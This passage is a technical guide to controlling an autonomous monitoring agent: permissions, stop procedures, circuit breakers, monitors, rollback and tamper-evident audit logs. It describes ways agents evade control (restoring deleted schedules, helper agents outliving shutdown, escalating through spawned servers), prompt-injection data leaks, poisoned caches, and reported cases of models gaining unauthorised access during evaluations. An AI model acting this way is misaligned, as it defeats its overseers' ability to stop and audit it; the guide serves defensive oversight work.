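The tiers also measure how unusual a reading is, not how safe it is to act. For the 200-metric service, noise alone would open the top tier about 194 times a month. According to the course, the agent rolls back when a release preceded the alarm, but the file contains no such condition, so the model has to check whether one did.

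The team can put the condition in code and limit the runbook to a few metrics that a bad release would affect. Suppose it chooses five metrics, releases new versions twice a day and permits a rollback only within an hour of a release. The five metrics produce about five false alarms a month, and one in 12 hourly readings falls within an hour of a release. A false alarm would therefore permit a rollback about once every two and a half months. A real fault that first shows up two hours after a release would have to wait for a person.

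At the top tier, the agent can open a pull request, which could change the file that defines the tiers. The code repository should therefore require the service owner's approval for any change to that file.

### How AWS and Microsoft set permissions

AWS Ops Agent starts with read-only access. Before it can change anything, the customer must register an additional "action role" and switch on agent actions. *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations* (Takayama, 2026) tested this feature three days after its release in August. The role AWS creates by default permits almost every operation on every resource, except most operations on identities, accounts and credentials.

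AWS treats the role as an upper limit on the agent's permissions. The agent can make a change only if the role permits it, AWS includes the operation on its own list of supported actions, and an operator approves that particular change. The agent then receives temporary credentials that cover only the approved operation and resources.

Takayama broke a test database's connection by deleting a firewall rule. The agent diagnosed the fault and planned to restore the rule, but could not because the operation was not on AWS's list. In another test, the agent asked for approval to add a missing network route, received it and repaired the connection.

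AWS blocks some operations even if the agent's role permits them and the operator approves. The agent will not delete resources or change the permission boundaries that confine it. It also will not give another service a role to run with, because it could then start a server with more access than it has and use that server to get around its limits.

According to Microsoft's June 2026 documentation for Azure SRE Agent, permissions determine which resources the agent can reach, and run modes determine whether it asks before acting. In Review mode, the agent proposes a change to Azure infrastructure and waits for an administrator's approval. In Autonomous mode, it makes the change and reports it afterwards.

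The agent as a whole defaults to Review, but this setting applies only where a response plan or scheduled task has no mode of its own. Response plans and scheduled tasks default to Autonomous, so an owner who sees "Review" on the settings page may have an agent that acts on its own whenever an incident arrives. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents and advises customers to watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks before making any trigger autonomous.

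Review mode also doesn't cover emails, Microsoft Teams messages or queries to outside data sources, which the agent can send without approval unless the customer adds separate controls. An email to all of a company's customers could do more damage than a server restart.

Access is the main limit on an autonomous agent. Microsoft gives the agent the Reader role by default, and the customer must grant any permission to make changes. Even with that permission, the agent cannot delete anything or use any command for Azure's store of passwords and keys. But Microsoft's list of available commands includes creating role assignments, which grant access to people or programs. The team should therefore never give the agent a role that can assign roles.

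| | AWS Ops Agent | Azure SRE Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Access at the start | Read-only | Read-only |
| To allow changes | Register an action role and switch on agent actions | Grant the agent's account a role that can write |
| Approval of infrastructure changes | For every change | In Review mode only |
| Possible changes | Those on AWS's list | Nearly any command its role permits |
| Blocked outright | Deletion, permission boundaries, passing on roles | Deletion, the store of passwords and keys |

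Microsoft's documentation from May also mentions a ReadOnly mode, but its page on run modes lists only Review and Autonomous. A customer who wants an agent that never changes anything can rely on the Reader role, which Azure enforces in every run mode.

AWS's design protects better against a wrong or hostile change, but it requires someone to be awake. In an example from Microsoft, a server's memory use reaches 94% at 3:47 a.m., and the agent proposes a restart. In Review mode, the server keeps running short of memory until an administrator approves the restart, and a tired administrator may approve it without reading the evidence. For a few reversible changes, such as the 200-metric service's rollback, advance approval with strict argument checks is a reasonable compromise.

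### Wide reading and narrow writing

Tight limits can prevent an agent from finding the cause of a fault. AWS warns that an agent without access to supporting infrastructure may miss a root cause there. If the insurer's agent had been able to read only the website's error rate, it would not have found the 13:52 release or known that the older system accepts only 50 requests a second. It might have blamed the older system for refusing requests when the website was sending too many.

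This objection applies mainly to read access. An agent can diagnose a database fault without permission to alter the database, so the team can give it broad read access while restricting what it can change. For faults that span several teams, AWS recommends giving each application's agent read-only access to the shared systems it depends on. AWS also warns that too broad a scope slows investigations because the agent has more resources to consider.

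Giving an agent wide read access can expose confidential information. Logs often contain names, addresses and other personal data, and the agent may copy them into its report. According to its June documentation, AWS does not filter personal data out of the agent's summaries and advises customers to remove it from logs before storing them. The report's readers may also have less access than the agent, so an engineer who isn't allowed to see payment records could learn their contents from a report about a payment fault.

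An agent that only reads can also leak company data. Willison (2026) explains that a hostile instruction can make a model add private information to a web address and then request that address, which sends the information to whoever runs the site. The read-only gateway that would have stopped the Philadelphia tip would allow this, because fetching a page is a GET request. Anthropic tries to prevent such leaks by letting Claude's fetch tool open only exact addresses that the user entered or its search tool returned, but in July 2026 Ayush Paul found a flaw in that design. A monitoring agent rarely needs the open web, so its destination allowlist can block this route altogether.

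The team can also adjust the agent's access as its needs change. The 200-metric agent could always read numerical metrics from every system its service depends on, since these seldom identify anyone, but read full logs only from its own service. If the metrics suggest a problem in another team's database, the harness could grant access to that database's logs for an hour and record the reason. If those logs hold customer data, the other team's on-call engineer would approve the request first, which might delay the diagnosis at night.

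## Stopping the agent and undoing what it did

Permission limits restrict how often an agent can act and how much each action can cost. The total damage also depends on how long the agent keeps acting after something goes wrong:

greatest loss = actions per hour × greatest loss per action × hours until it stops

If an agent can take 10 actions an hour and each can cost at most €50, it can lose up to €3,000 in six hours. Over 72 days, the time Anthropic took to discover the false tip in Philadelphia, it could lose up to €864,000. These maximums hold only if ordinary code enforces the hourly limit. Some losses, such as those from a leaked customer list, have no reliable maximum. The hours must also be counted until the agent's last action takes effect, which may be well after an engineer kills its process.

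### What survives a killed process

Killing a process ends only the computation running at that moment. A durable agent can resume afterwards because its schedules, queued work, saved state and credentials are stored outside the process.

| What survives | In the 200-metric service | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Schedules and triggers | The timer for the next hourly run | Disabling the timer and any code that recreates it |
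| Queued work | A rollback request waiting in the release system | Cancelling it there |
| Saved state | A checkpoint from a half-finished investigation | Keeping it out of the next run |
| Credentials | A token that can start the rollback runbook | Revoking it and every token derived from it |

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a shutdown that appears to succeed. The operator gets confirmation that the agent was cancelled, revokes its token and sees the process exit. But the agent had already put a message in another system's queue, and a worker there still acts on it.

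Deleting an agent's stored schedules may not stop it. In Cloudflare's sample code, the agent registers its regular tasks every time it starts, so one webhook can wake it and restore the schedules an engineer has just deleted. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that helper agents can keep running after someone terminates the agent that launched them. A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, has no command that cancels all tasks at once. According to *Airlock* (2026), the operator has to list the tasks and cancel them one at a time.

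A stop command can also report success too early. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* describes three attempts to interrupt a 30-second command. Each time, the harness immediately reported "aborted before completion", but the command ran to the end. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, found the same kind of fault in six open-source agent frameworks, where a tool could complete its action after the run appeared cancelled to the calling program.

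Pausing for approval was unreliable too. Five of the six frameworks can hold an action until a person approves it, but in all five, another action in the same step ran during the pause. In 1,000 random LangGraph workflows that Khan generated, all 577 actions in the same step as the approval request ran before anyone answered, while none of the 331 unrelated actions in later steps did. A team can therefore reduce the risk by putting each approval in its own step. Khan's more general remedy is a gate outside the framework that every action has to pass. It blocked all the violations in the tests and added about a millisecond per change, but it can't stop an action that reaches the outside world by another route.

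### A stop procedure

For the 200-metric service, the team could write the following procedure and rehearse it:

1. Revoke the agent's credentials, including any it passed to helper agents, and have the release system refuse its requests.
2. Disable the timer, the webhooks and any start-up code that would restore them. Leave the detection script running.
3. Drain the queues without carrying out what is in them. Mark each item as cancelled, completed or unknown.
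4. Preserve the evidence, including the agent's memory, the queued items and the state of the process. Record who stopped the agent and when.
5. Restart under review, with new credentials and read-only access.

Engineers revoke the agent's authority first because a running agent could otherwise create new schedules or refill a queue while they were emptying it. But revocation alone doesn't stop work that another system has already accepted. Zhu and Wang tested this with an action scheduled before the shutdown. The action still took effect in two runs that only cancelled the task and in one that only withdrew the agent's authority. It failed in two runs where the receiving system also refused anything that relied on the old authority. Their procedure returns "indeterminate" if nobody can establish whether an action is still pending, and it never counts a timeout as a successful stop.

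Engineers should preserve evidence where possible during the earlier steps. AI Investigations, an online playbook, recommends suspending a process instead of killing it, because killing it erases its memory. Engineers should also copy queued items before deleting them. If they can't stop ongoing harm any other way, they should kill the process and accept the loss of evidence. CSC Isle of Man, the island's cyber security centre, also gives priority to stopping ongoing harm, and advises keeping containment steps reversible. Afterwards, engineers need to search for anything the agent left behind, such as new accounts, keys, webhooks or scheduled tasks.

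Restarting from saved state can bring the problem back. In tests of command-line agents, *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) found that resumed sessions kept their scheduled tasks but not their permission mode, and that a forged transcript entry loaded as if the user had written it. Starting a new session and restoring only what someone has checked is safer. NVIDIA's OpenShell, which runs agents in sandboxes, issues new credentials at each restart and invalidates the old ones, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026).

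Any on-call engineer should be able to start the procedure alone, and so should an automatic rule. A mistaken stop does little harm here, because the script still sends its alarms to a person. Restarting the agent should require the service owner's approval.

Automatic stops will sometimes cut off the wrong agent. *Optional Traps* (2026) planted a fake credential and revoked access for any agent that used it. Three attacking agents lost access between 39 and 59 seconds after receiving the bait, and the gateway refused their next 58 requests. Other agents kept working because each had its own identity. In another run, a legitimate agent that already held the correct key chose the planted one and lost its access too.

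### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker stops an agent that is repeating itself, failing or spending too much. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects and confirmed 68 loops without an effective limit, in 47 projects. Most frameworks offer a limit, but developers omit it, set it wrongly or put it outside the loop that repeats. In one project, the code kept calling the model as long as the model requested web searches, and each result made the next prompt longer. The scan covers only loops visible in the code, so it can't find an agent that makes no progress for other reasons.

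A simple way to detect repetition is to compare fingerprints of the agent's tool calls. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines a loop as two identical calls, i and j, no more than W steps apart:

fingerprint(i) = fingerprint(j), with 0 < j − i ≤ W

That rule would stop an agent at its first repeated call, which is too strict when an agent has reason to check something twice. The coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) keeps fingerprints of its last 20 calls and detects a loop within three repetitions. The 200-metric service could combine this method with limits on errors, cost and time:

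```
before each tool call:
    if the breaker is open:
        refuse the call
    f = fingerprint of the tool name and arguments
    add f to the last 20 fingerprints
    if f now appears 4 times,
       or 6 of the last 10 calls failed,
       or this step could take the run's cost above $2,
       or the run has lasted 10 minutes:
        open the breaker, end the run, alert the engineer
    else if f now appears 3 times:
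        refuse the call and warn the model
```

Suppose the agent keeps searching the logs for "payment timeout" and finding nothing. The harness refuses the third identical search with a message suggesting another approach. A fourth attempt opens the circuit breaker. The message is worth including because it often works. In *RADAgent* (2026), a system that runs genetic analyses, a similar prompt ended 12 of 14 loops, and the other two ran until they reached the cap on calls.

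If each search ends at the current time, its arguments change every time and the fingerprints never match. The harness can leave the end time out of the fingerprint, and the cost and time limits can stop repeated searches that the fingerprints still miss. After a rollback, the agent may have good reason to repeat a call, such as reading the error rate every minute, and those fingerprints will match. A separate tool can take the readings in ordinary code, wait between them, and return one result.

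The time limit also needs its own timer, because a check before each call can't interrupt a call that hangs. When the timer runs out, the harness should revoke the run's credentials, because in three of Khan's six frameworks an action could still take effect after the calling program had received a timeout. Like the count of rollbacks, the breaker's state has to outlast a single run, so it belongs in the control store. The breaker should stay open until a person closes it.

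#### Monitors that can end a run

Khurana (2026), in *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents*, uses a monitor made entirely of fixed rules to supervise agents that write data-processing code. After each agent finishes a step, the monitor returns one of five verdicts: continue, warn, pause, abort or retry. It makes no model calls and took 0.1 to 0.2 seconds per task, out of 16 to 37 seconds in total. Its thresholds include these:

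| Check | Warning | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Revisions of the code | 2 | 4 |
| Rows lost | 30% | 90% |
| Running time | 60 seconds | 300 seconds |
| Share of budget spent | 80% | 100% |

The monitor can detect errors that the model would probably overlook. If an agent joins two tables incorrectly, the result may have sensible column names but many times more rows than it should, which a row count reveals immediately. Khurana tuned the thresholds on 30 data-processing tasks, so a monitoring team would need to set its own, allowing for correct steps that remove most of the rows. Averaging hourly readings by day, for example, removes 96% of them.

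Fixed rules work less well when the harm depends on what an action means. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes a classifier for such cases. Anthropic built it after three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security evaluations. The classifier looks for aggressive attempts to probe or escape the test environment, and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

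Anthropic had previously reviewed most evaluations by sampling transcripts afterwards. When the classifier detects a behaviour, waiting for a review no longer adds to the exposure. But the classifier might well have missed the Philadelphia tip, because that test deliberately gave the model web access. A monitoring team would have to define what is out of scope for its own agent. Ending the agent's task must also leave the original alarm active, or an attacker could silence a warning by making the agent look suspicious.

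### Authority that expires

A circuit breaker works only if the code that runs it is working. An agent's authority can instead be set to expire unless something renews it. A controller outside the agent might issue a token that lasts ten minutes and replace it every five, as long as the agent is responding and its breaker is closed. If the agent, the controller or the network between them fails, the token expires within ten minutes. In the €50 example, the agent could lose at most €500 in that time, even if it used its whole hourly allowance.

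The controller can tell whether the agent is responding by using a heartbeat, a short message that a program sends at regular intervals to show that it is still running. Under *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), each agent declares an interval, and the server marks the agent unreachable after 2.5 intervals of silence, which allows for one lost message and some network delay. The server would detect a failure after two and a half minutes if heartbeats were sent every minute, but after two and a half hours if the 200-metric agent sent one only at each hourly run. A small program running alongside the agent could therefore send the heartbeat every minute, while the controller separately checks that each hourly run finishes.

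Heartbeats can also deliver a stop order to a running task. Khan tested Temporal, a system for running long jobs, in which a task can receive a cancellation only by sending heartbeats. A task that sent heartbeats stopped without taking its action, but the same task without heartbeats completed the action after it had already appeared cancelled to the caller.

But an agent that is doing the wrong thing can still send normal heartbeats. The 200-metric team could add a longer permit that a person must renew, perhaps every week, which would limit the loss in the example to €84,000. Some events should end the agent's authority at once. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists changes to the model or prompt, leaked credentials, poisoned memory, unusual patterns of calls and detected injections.

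If the controller breaks during an outage, the agent's permission to roll back expires when the service most needs it, so the on-call engineer needs a way to start the runbook without the agent. Expiry also has the same gap as revocation, because a queued action may run without checking the token again.

### When the monitor fails silently

A monitor that has stopped working sends no alarms, which looks the same as a healthy service. Missing heartbeats reveal a crashed process, but heartbeats can continue while the detector reads an empty table or the report queue rejects every message. The team can test the whole path by planting a fault that must raise an alarm.

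For the 200-metric service, a test program could cause a small copy of the order page to return errors once a day, at a random time. The collector reads the copy's error rate as a 201st metric, the script should raise an alarm at its next run, and the agent should file a report. A separate program calls the on-call engineer if the report doesn't arrive within 90 minutes. This method also tests the collector, which would be skipped by the easier method of writing a false number straight into the metrics database.

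The agent shouldn't be able to distinguish test alarms from real ones, because it might handle them differently. The harness must be able to identify the tests so that it can direct any rollback to the copy and keep the test readings out of the baseline. The test program can fail too, so the on-call engineer should receive a short message each day the test passes and investigate if none comes.

If the monitor catches all 30 faults planted in a month of daily tests, its true miss rate for faults of that kind could still be almost 10%. The tests also cover only the faults that somebody thought to plant, so the team should vary the faults and include some from past incidents.

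Planted faults can also test the harness. Shah and Kathrotia put one fault into each of 120 runs. The six kinds of fault included approvals reused after a rollback and model caches the harness had failed to reset. Checks in ordinary code found 110 of the 120 faults and raised no false alarms in 120 clean runs.

### What a rollback leaves behind

Once the agent has stopped, the team has to undo its mistakes, and restoring files or an earlier release fixes only some of them. Suppose the 200-metric agent attributes errors to release 212, restores release 211, saves a note about the cause and emails customers. The engineers then find that a network fault caused the errors, so they bring 212 back. The note still lists 212 as the cause, and the team can't recall the email, only send a correction.

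A complete rollback therefore has to cover the agent's transcript and memory as well as the environment. It may also have to cover the model's cache. The server that runs a model often saves time by keeping the model's intermediate calculations for text it has already read. If the harness deletes a passage from the transcript but the server keeps the calculations for that passage, the passage can still influence the model.

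In *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested whether text removed from a transcript could still influence a model through its cache. They had seven open-weight models read material that gave an attacker's address as the recipient for a sensitive file. They then removed the material from the transcript, kept the cache and had each model choose where to send the file. In 25 of 63 cases, the model chose the attacker's address, although it no longer appeared in the request. After the researchers rebuilt the cache from the corrected transcript, the models never chose that address.

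Two of the models made the wrong choice in all nine of their cases, and three never did. The problem arises only when a server keeps one session's cache after the application has dropped part of the text. Caches that reuse calculations only for text still present in the request are safe. A monitoring agent that starts a new session for every run also avoids the problem between runs. If a provider hides its cache, Shah and Kathrotia recommend resending the corrected prompt without any saved server state.

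Their rollback record links the snapshots of the environment, transcript and memory to the matching cache, and lists the actions that have already taken effect. Without such a list, recovery can repeat those actions. In two of the frameworks Khan tested, an action before an approval request ran again when the agent resumed. Recovery should never roll back the control store with the rest, because an older copy would mark used approvals as unused and show a tripped circuit breaker as still closed.

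### Holding actions until they are checked

Some actions can't be undone, so the harness can delay them until it has checked the whole task. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this. While the agent works, the system makes file changes in a temporary copy and holds outgoing messages and requests in an outbox. It then checks the planned actions together, along with the data each one depends on. If they pass, it applies the file changes and sends the messages and requests. Otherwise, it discards them all.

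Checking the whole task catches problems that no single step reveals. In one example from the Cordon paper, an agent investigating an outage reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises the log and prepares a Slack message. Each step is reasonable, but the message may expose the key. Cordon tracks where the message's content came from, as a system of provenance labels does, so it can hold the message back even if the key appears in a different form.

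Chen and colleagues ran an agent on 45 tasks that led to a forbidden action. Without protection, the agent completed the action in all 45. Methods based on existing defences stopped it in time in 14 tasks, and Cordon stopped it in all 45. With only 45 tasks tested, Cordon's true failure rate on similar tasks could still be about 6%. Attackers who knew Cordon's rules might get past it more often.

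Staging doesn't suit every action. The 200-metric agent can hold an email or a pull request until the end of its run, but it can't check whether a rollback worked until the rollback has happened. The runbook therefore still depends on checks made in advance. A held message can also become outdated, so the harness should check it again just before release. The stop procedure has to empty the outbox along with the other queues.

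The delay is usually worth accepting for messages to customers or outside organisations. In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies from four other countries recommended "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" in joint guidance on adopting AI agents (CISA, 2026, quoted in TinyFish). An alert to the on-call engineer should bypass the outbox, because a delayed alarm could do more harm than a badly worded one.

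## Logs that show what happened and cannot be quietly changed

Once the team has stopped an agent and undone its mistakes, somebody has to find out what went wrong. The investigator needs a log that records, for each action, what the agent saw, which memory it used, what it did, under whose authority, and what followed. The investigator also needs some assurance that nobody has changed the log since.

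Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies of agents' logs in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* and concluded that detailed logs do not necessarily provide sufficient evidence. For example, a log might contain every prompt and reply but not the permission behind an action. An investigator could use it to prove that the agent rolled back a release, but not to tell whether the agent was allowed to.

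### The fields of one record

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a logging system with eight fields for each action: the action the model proposed, the rules that checked it, any human approval, the command that ran, its effects, the data the model had used, the software versions, and any other agent that requested the action. Shah and Kathrotia propose a format that adds a count of how often the agent has used an approval and also covers events that aren't tool calls, such as compaction and memory writes.

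The next table combines the two formats for one alarm in the 200-metric service. On 3 May, release 212 went live at 13:54, the order page's error rate triggered an alarm at 14:00, and the agent started a rollback at 14:02.

| Question | Field | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Which event is this? | Position | Run 2951, step 31, 14:02:11 by the harness's clock, hash of the previous record |
| What did the agent see? | Inputs | Error rate of 1.4% against a 3σ limit of 0.3%; release history; log search 6, labelled untrusted; a fingerprint of each |
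| Which memory did it use? | Notes retrieved | Note 87, version 2, labelled as the agent's inference, ranked first of three |
| What did it do? | Proposed action | Roll back the order service to 211 |
| | Command that ran | Rollback runbook, order service, 212 to 211 |
| Under whose authority? | Approval | The service owner approved the runbook on 2 March; tier file version 19; rollback 1 of 1 today |
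| | Checks | Permitted service, previous release, within an hour of the release: all passed |
| Which software was running? | Versions | Model, prompt, harness and tools |
| What followed? | Result | The release system reported 211 live at 14:04 |

The log records the proposed action and the command that ran in separate fields because a faulty tool might make them differ. It takes the result from the release system because the agent could misinterpret it.

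The harness should write everything except the result before it runs the command, then add the result as a second record. If the harness crashes in between, the investigator will find an action with an unknown outcome rather than no trace of it. Later evidence, such as a normal error rate at 15:00, also goes in a new record that refers to the old one, so nobody needs to edit the log.

Runs in which the agent does nothing need records too. When the agent dismissed the payment alarm on 9 June because of an outdated note from March, it took no action that an ordinary log would contain. An investigator could use the "notes retrieved" field to find that note.

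Zhang and colleagues recommend logging the rank of each retrieved document as well. If the same document ranks highly in many unrelated sessions, somebody may have planted it. The same check works for memory notes. They also recommend logging where each piece of outside text appeared in the prompt, because a model is more likely to follow instructions near the prompt's end.

Fixed fields also make a log easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues simulated an attack and searched the logs for the rule check on one destructive command. A text search of an ordinary log returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search by field returned only the correct one. A text search for the agent that had requested the command returned 13 matches, one of them correct. The researchers invented the incident and wrote both searches themselves, so an engineer with a good log-analysis tool would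 probably gain less from fixed fields.

### What standard tracing leaves out

Many teams already record their software's activity with OpenTelemetry, an open standard for telemetry. It describes a run as a set of spans, each covering one operation. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a span can include the agent's name and version, the model, the number of tokens and the type of any error. The agent's instructions and messages are "opt-in", so a team that keeps the default settings may know that the model read 12,000 tokens but not what they contained.

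OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* makes recording retrieved documents and search queries opt-in as well, and warns that query text may be sensitive. At minimum, the entry for a retrieved document contains an identifier and a relevance score, which would identify note 87 but not the version the model read. The conventions are still in development, so the fields may change. TrueFoundry's *OpenTelemetry GenAI semantic conventions* describes a newer edition that covers memory operations.

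According to Shah and Kathrotia, the standard spans don't record trust labels, which constraints a summary dropped, where merged memories came from, or how many times an agent has used an approval. A team can add these as extra fields and send them through its existing tracing system. But many tracing systems keep only a sample of runs to save money, and the audit log needs every record.

### A comparison on 240 runs

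Shah and Kathrotia's test with planted faults shows how much the missing fields matter. Half of its 240 runs were clean. These included approved privileged actions, compaction, merged memories, delegation and successful rollbacks, so a crude check could easily have mistaken them for faults. The other 120 runs contained one fault each, with 20 runs for each of six kinds:

- A tool result contained an injected instruction and a forged claim about its source.
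- Compaction dropped a user's constraint.
- A merged memory lost the limits on its authority.
- The agent reused an approval after a rollback.
- A rollback left the model's cache unchanged.
- A helper agent exceeded its permissions or misused untrusted data.

The researchers then checked how many faults they could detect from each kind of log and how often they could identify the exact step where a fault began.

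| Log | Faults detected | Clean runs wrongly flagged | Faults traced to the exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry spans | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Full records, checked by ordinary code | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Full records, with model checks added | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

Checks on the OpenTelemetry spans raised 70 alerts, of which only 28 were correct. The spans don't record approvals, so the checks flagged many privileged actions that somebody had approved. If the 200-metric agent ran 109 times a day, a 35% false-alarm rate would produce about 38 false alerts daily. Checks on the log of tool calls raised no false alerts but found only 20 of the 120 faults, because most faults happened between tool calls.

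With full records, ordinary code missed ten faults. In all ten, a summary had dropped a constraint but kept every identifier the code could look for. Additional model checks found eight of them.

Shah and Kathrotia also removed one group of fields at a time to see how many faults they could still trace to the exact step. With every field, they traced 118. They traced 58 without the links between inputs and outputs, 78 without the approval and cache fields, and 100 without the comparisons of text before and after a rewrite. The losses of 60, 40 and 18 add up to exactly 118, as they would if each planted fault left its trace in only one group, so the faults match the record format very closely.

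The test therefore shows that the full records contain enough information to find these six kinds of fault, and that the two thinner logs usually don't. It can't show what share of a real agent's failures the records would reveal. If the 200-metric agent reads accurate data but blames the wrong release, every check will pass. A harder test would have outsiders plant the faults without seeing the record format. Shah and Kathrotia call for broader tests on live workloads.

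Although there were no false alarms in 120 clean runs, the true rate could still be about 2.5%, which at 109 runs a day would mean nearly three false alerts daily.

Recording adds almost no delay. In 20,000 trials, creating a record took a median of 12.5 to 22.1 microseconds for seven of the eight kinds of event, and 81.6 microseconds for compaction. Even at the slowest of these medians, 40 records would add about three milliseconds to a run. The checks that use a model are much slower because each requires another model call.

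### Hash chains

A complete record is not much use if somebody can alter it unnoticed. A cryptographic hash function, H, turns any text into a short fingerprint called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32 bytes. Changing one character of the text completely changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

A hash chain links the records by calculating each hash from the new record, r(i), and the previous hash:

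h(i) = H(h(i−1), r(i))

Each hash therefore depends on every earlier record. The next table shows three records from 3 May with invented four-character hashes. Suppose somebody later changes the number of failed orders in the second record from 4,100 to 410.

| Record | Original content | Original hash | Hash recalculated after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:00, error rate 1.4%, alarm | 7c1e | 7c1e |
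| 2 | 14:01, log search finds 4,100 failed orders | 49a8 | d2b0 |
| 3 | 14:02, rollback from 212 to 211 | e016 | b75c |

An auditor recalculates the second hash from 7c1e and the edited text, gets d2b0, and finds that the log contains 49a8. If the editor has replaced 49a8 with d2b0, the mismatch moves to the third record, because its stored hash, e016, was computed from 49a8. The editor can fix that too by replacing e016 with b75c. The log is then consistent, and only someone who kept a copy of e016 can detect the change.

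The recorder must also turn the same record into the same bytes every time. Otherwise, two programs may write the same fields in a different order, or the same number as 1.4 and 1.40, and the hashes would differ even though nobody had tampered with the record. Flight Recorder avoids this by using a binary format with fixed rules for ordering fields and writing numbers.

Digital signatures make a log harder to rewrite, because anyone changing a record also needs the secret key that signs it. Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, combine signatures with a hash chain. Their system intercepts each tool call before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person, and records the decision. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives this combination of signing and chaining its highest rating for the integrity of evidence. The rating depends on who holds the key, because anyone who controlled both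 the log and the signing keys could produce a false history with valid signatures. Yuan and colleagues assume that the gateway is trustworthy.

When the recorder and the gate are in the same place, a call that passes the gate also leaves a record. AEGIS adds a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, which usually matters little when a model call takes a second or more. It blocked all 48 attacks in the AEGIS paper's own test and wrongly stopped six of 500 legitimate calls. All six were database queries that contained the word "OR", which also appears in a common attack. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* describes a similar control layer that keeps a hash-chained log of every tool call.

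### Merkle trees

A hash chain is slow to check when an auditor needs only one record. To prove that a record from March belongs to the log that ends today, the operator has to supply the chain from that record onwards.

A Merkle tree makes this proof much shorter. The recorder hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until a single hash remains at the top, called the root. With four records:

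root = H(H(h₁, h₂), H(h₃, h₄))

To prove that record 3 is in the tree, the operator supplies the record, h₄ and H(h₁, h₂). The auditor calculates h₃ from the record, combines it with h₄, combines the result with H(h₁, h₂), and compares the answer with the root. Doubling the number of records adds one hash to the proof, so proving one record among a million takes about 20 hashes (2²⁰ is 1,048,576), or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. The auditor learns nothing readable about the other records, which helps when they contain customer data.

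*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a log for cases where nobody trusts the operator that keeps it. For a log of 80 million events, a proof from a hash chain could take 800 megabytes, while one from the paper's tree structure needed three kilobytes. The prototype logged 1,750 events a second on one processor core, far more than a monitoring agent produces.

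The design provides two kinds of proof. A membership proof shows that a particular event is in the log. A consistency proof, which Crosby and Wallach call an incremental proof, compares two roots from different times and shows that the newer log still contains everything in the older one, unchanged and in the same order. An auditor who kept Monday's root can use it on Friday to check that nobody has rewritten Monday's records, without downloading them.

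Neither proof helps unless somebody asks for it. Crosby and Wallach point out that an operator who knows nobody will check an event can tamper with it without being caught. For the 200-metric service, a small program outside the agent's control could request a consistency proof every day and alert the service owner if the proof failed. This checks only that the records are unchanged, so a person or another program still has to examine what they contain.

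### Lodging the latest hash with someone else

An operator with full control of a log can rewrite it and recalculate every hash and root. The operator could keep two versions of the same week and show one to the customer and the other to the auditor. Each version would pass every internal check. The defence is to give the latest hash regularly to someone the operator doesn't control, so that any later version has to match it.

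Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this by tampering with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions, including the last two. The next table shows how often each design exposed the change. The last column gives the results when they compared the log with roots stored on a public blockchain.

| Tampering | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle tree | Chain, tree and outside copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a record | 90% | 100% | 100% |
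| Deleting a record | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Changing the order | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keeping two versions | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed changes to the final record because no later hash depended on it. The tree caught those changes because the recorder had already calculated a root for that batch of records. But the 90% and 100% figures for the first two designs assume that the tamperer doesn't change the stored hashes and roots. Someone who could recalculate them all could change records without either design detecting it, so the log needs the outside copy to protect it from its own operator.

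Where to send a log's hashes depends on who might later dispute the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for a company's internal audits. Two companies that already trust the same third party can use a timestamping authority, which signs each hash together with the time, or a shared transparency log, a public record that anyone can check for consistency. A blockchain is worth considering when the parties have not agreed in advance on anyone to trust.

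The researchers estimated that 100,000 records, in batches of 100, would cost $2.30 on a low-cost blockchain and $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. At the lower price, the records from an agent that produced 4,360 a day would cost about $3 a month. For the 200-metric service, emailing the latest hash to the company's auditors every hour would probably be enough, as long as nobody on the service team could delete the emails.

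The interval between hashes determines how much an intruder can rewrite without detection. If the harness sends a hash to the recipient at 14:00 and an intruder takes control at 14:40, the intruder can change the last 40 minutes of records. A batch of 100 records might take hours to fill on a quiet night, so the harness should send a hash every hour whether or not the batch is full. An operator could also delay a hash to gain time for rewriting, so the recipient needs an alert when one fails to arrive.

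### Storage and personal data

The records themselves take little space. Suppose each of the roughly 109 false alarms a day at 2σ starts a separate run. With 20 tool calls, and one record for each call and each result, a run produces 40 records. Shah and Kathrotia measured an average of 524 bytes per record:

109 runs × 40 records × 524 bytes ≈ 2.3 MB a day

That is about 0.8 gigabytes a year. If the model started only at 3σ, it would run about 170 times a month, and the records would take less than four megabytes a month.

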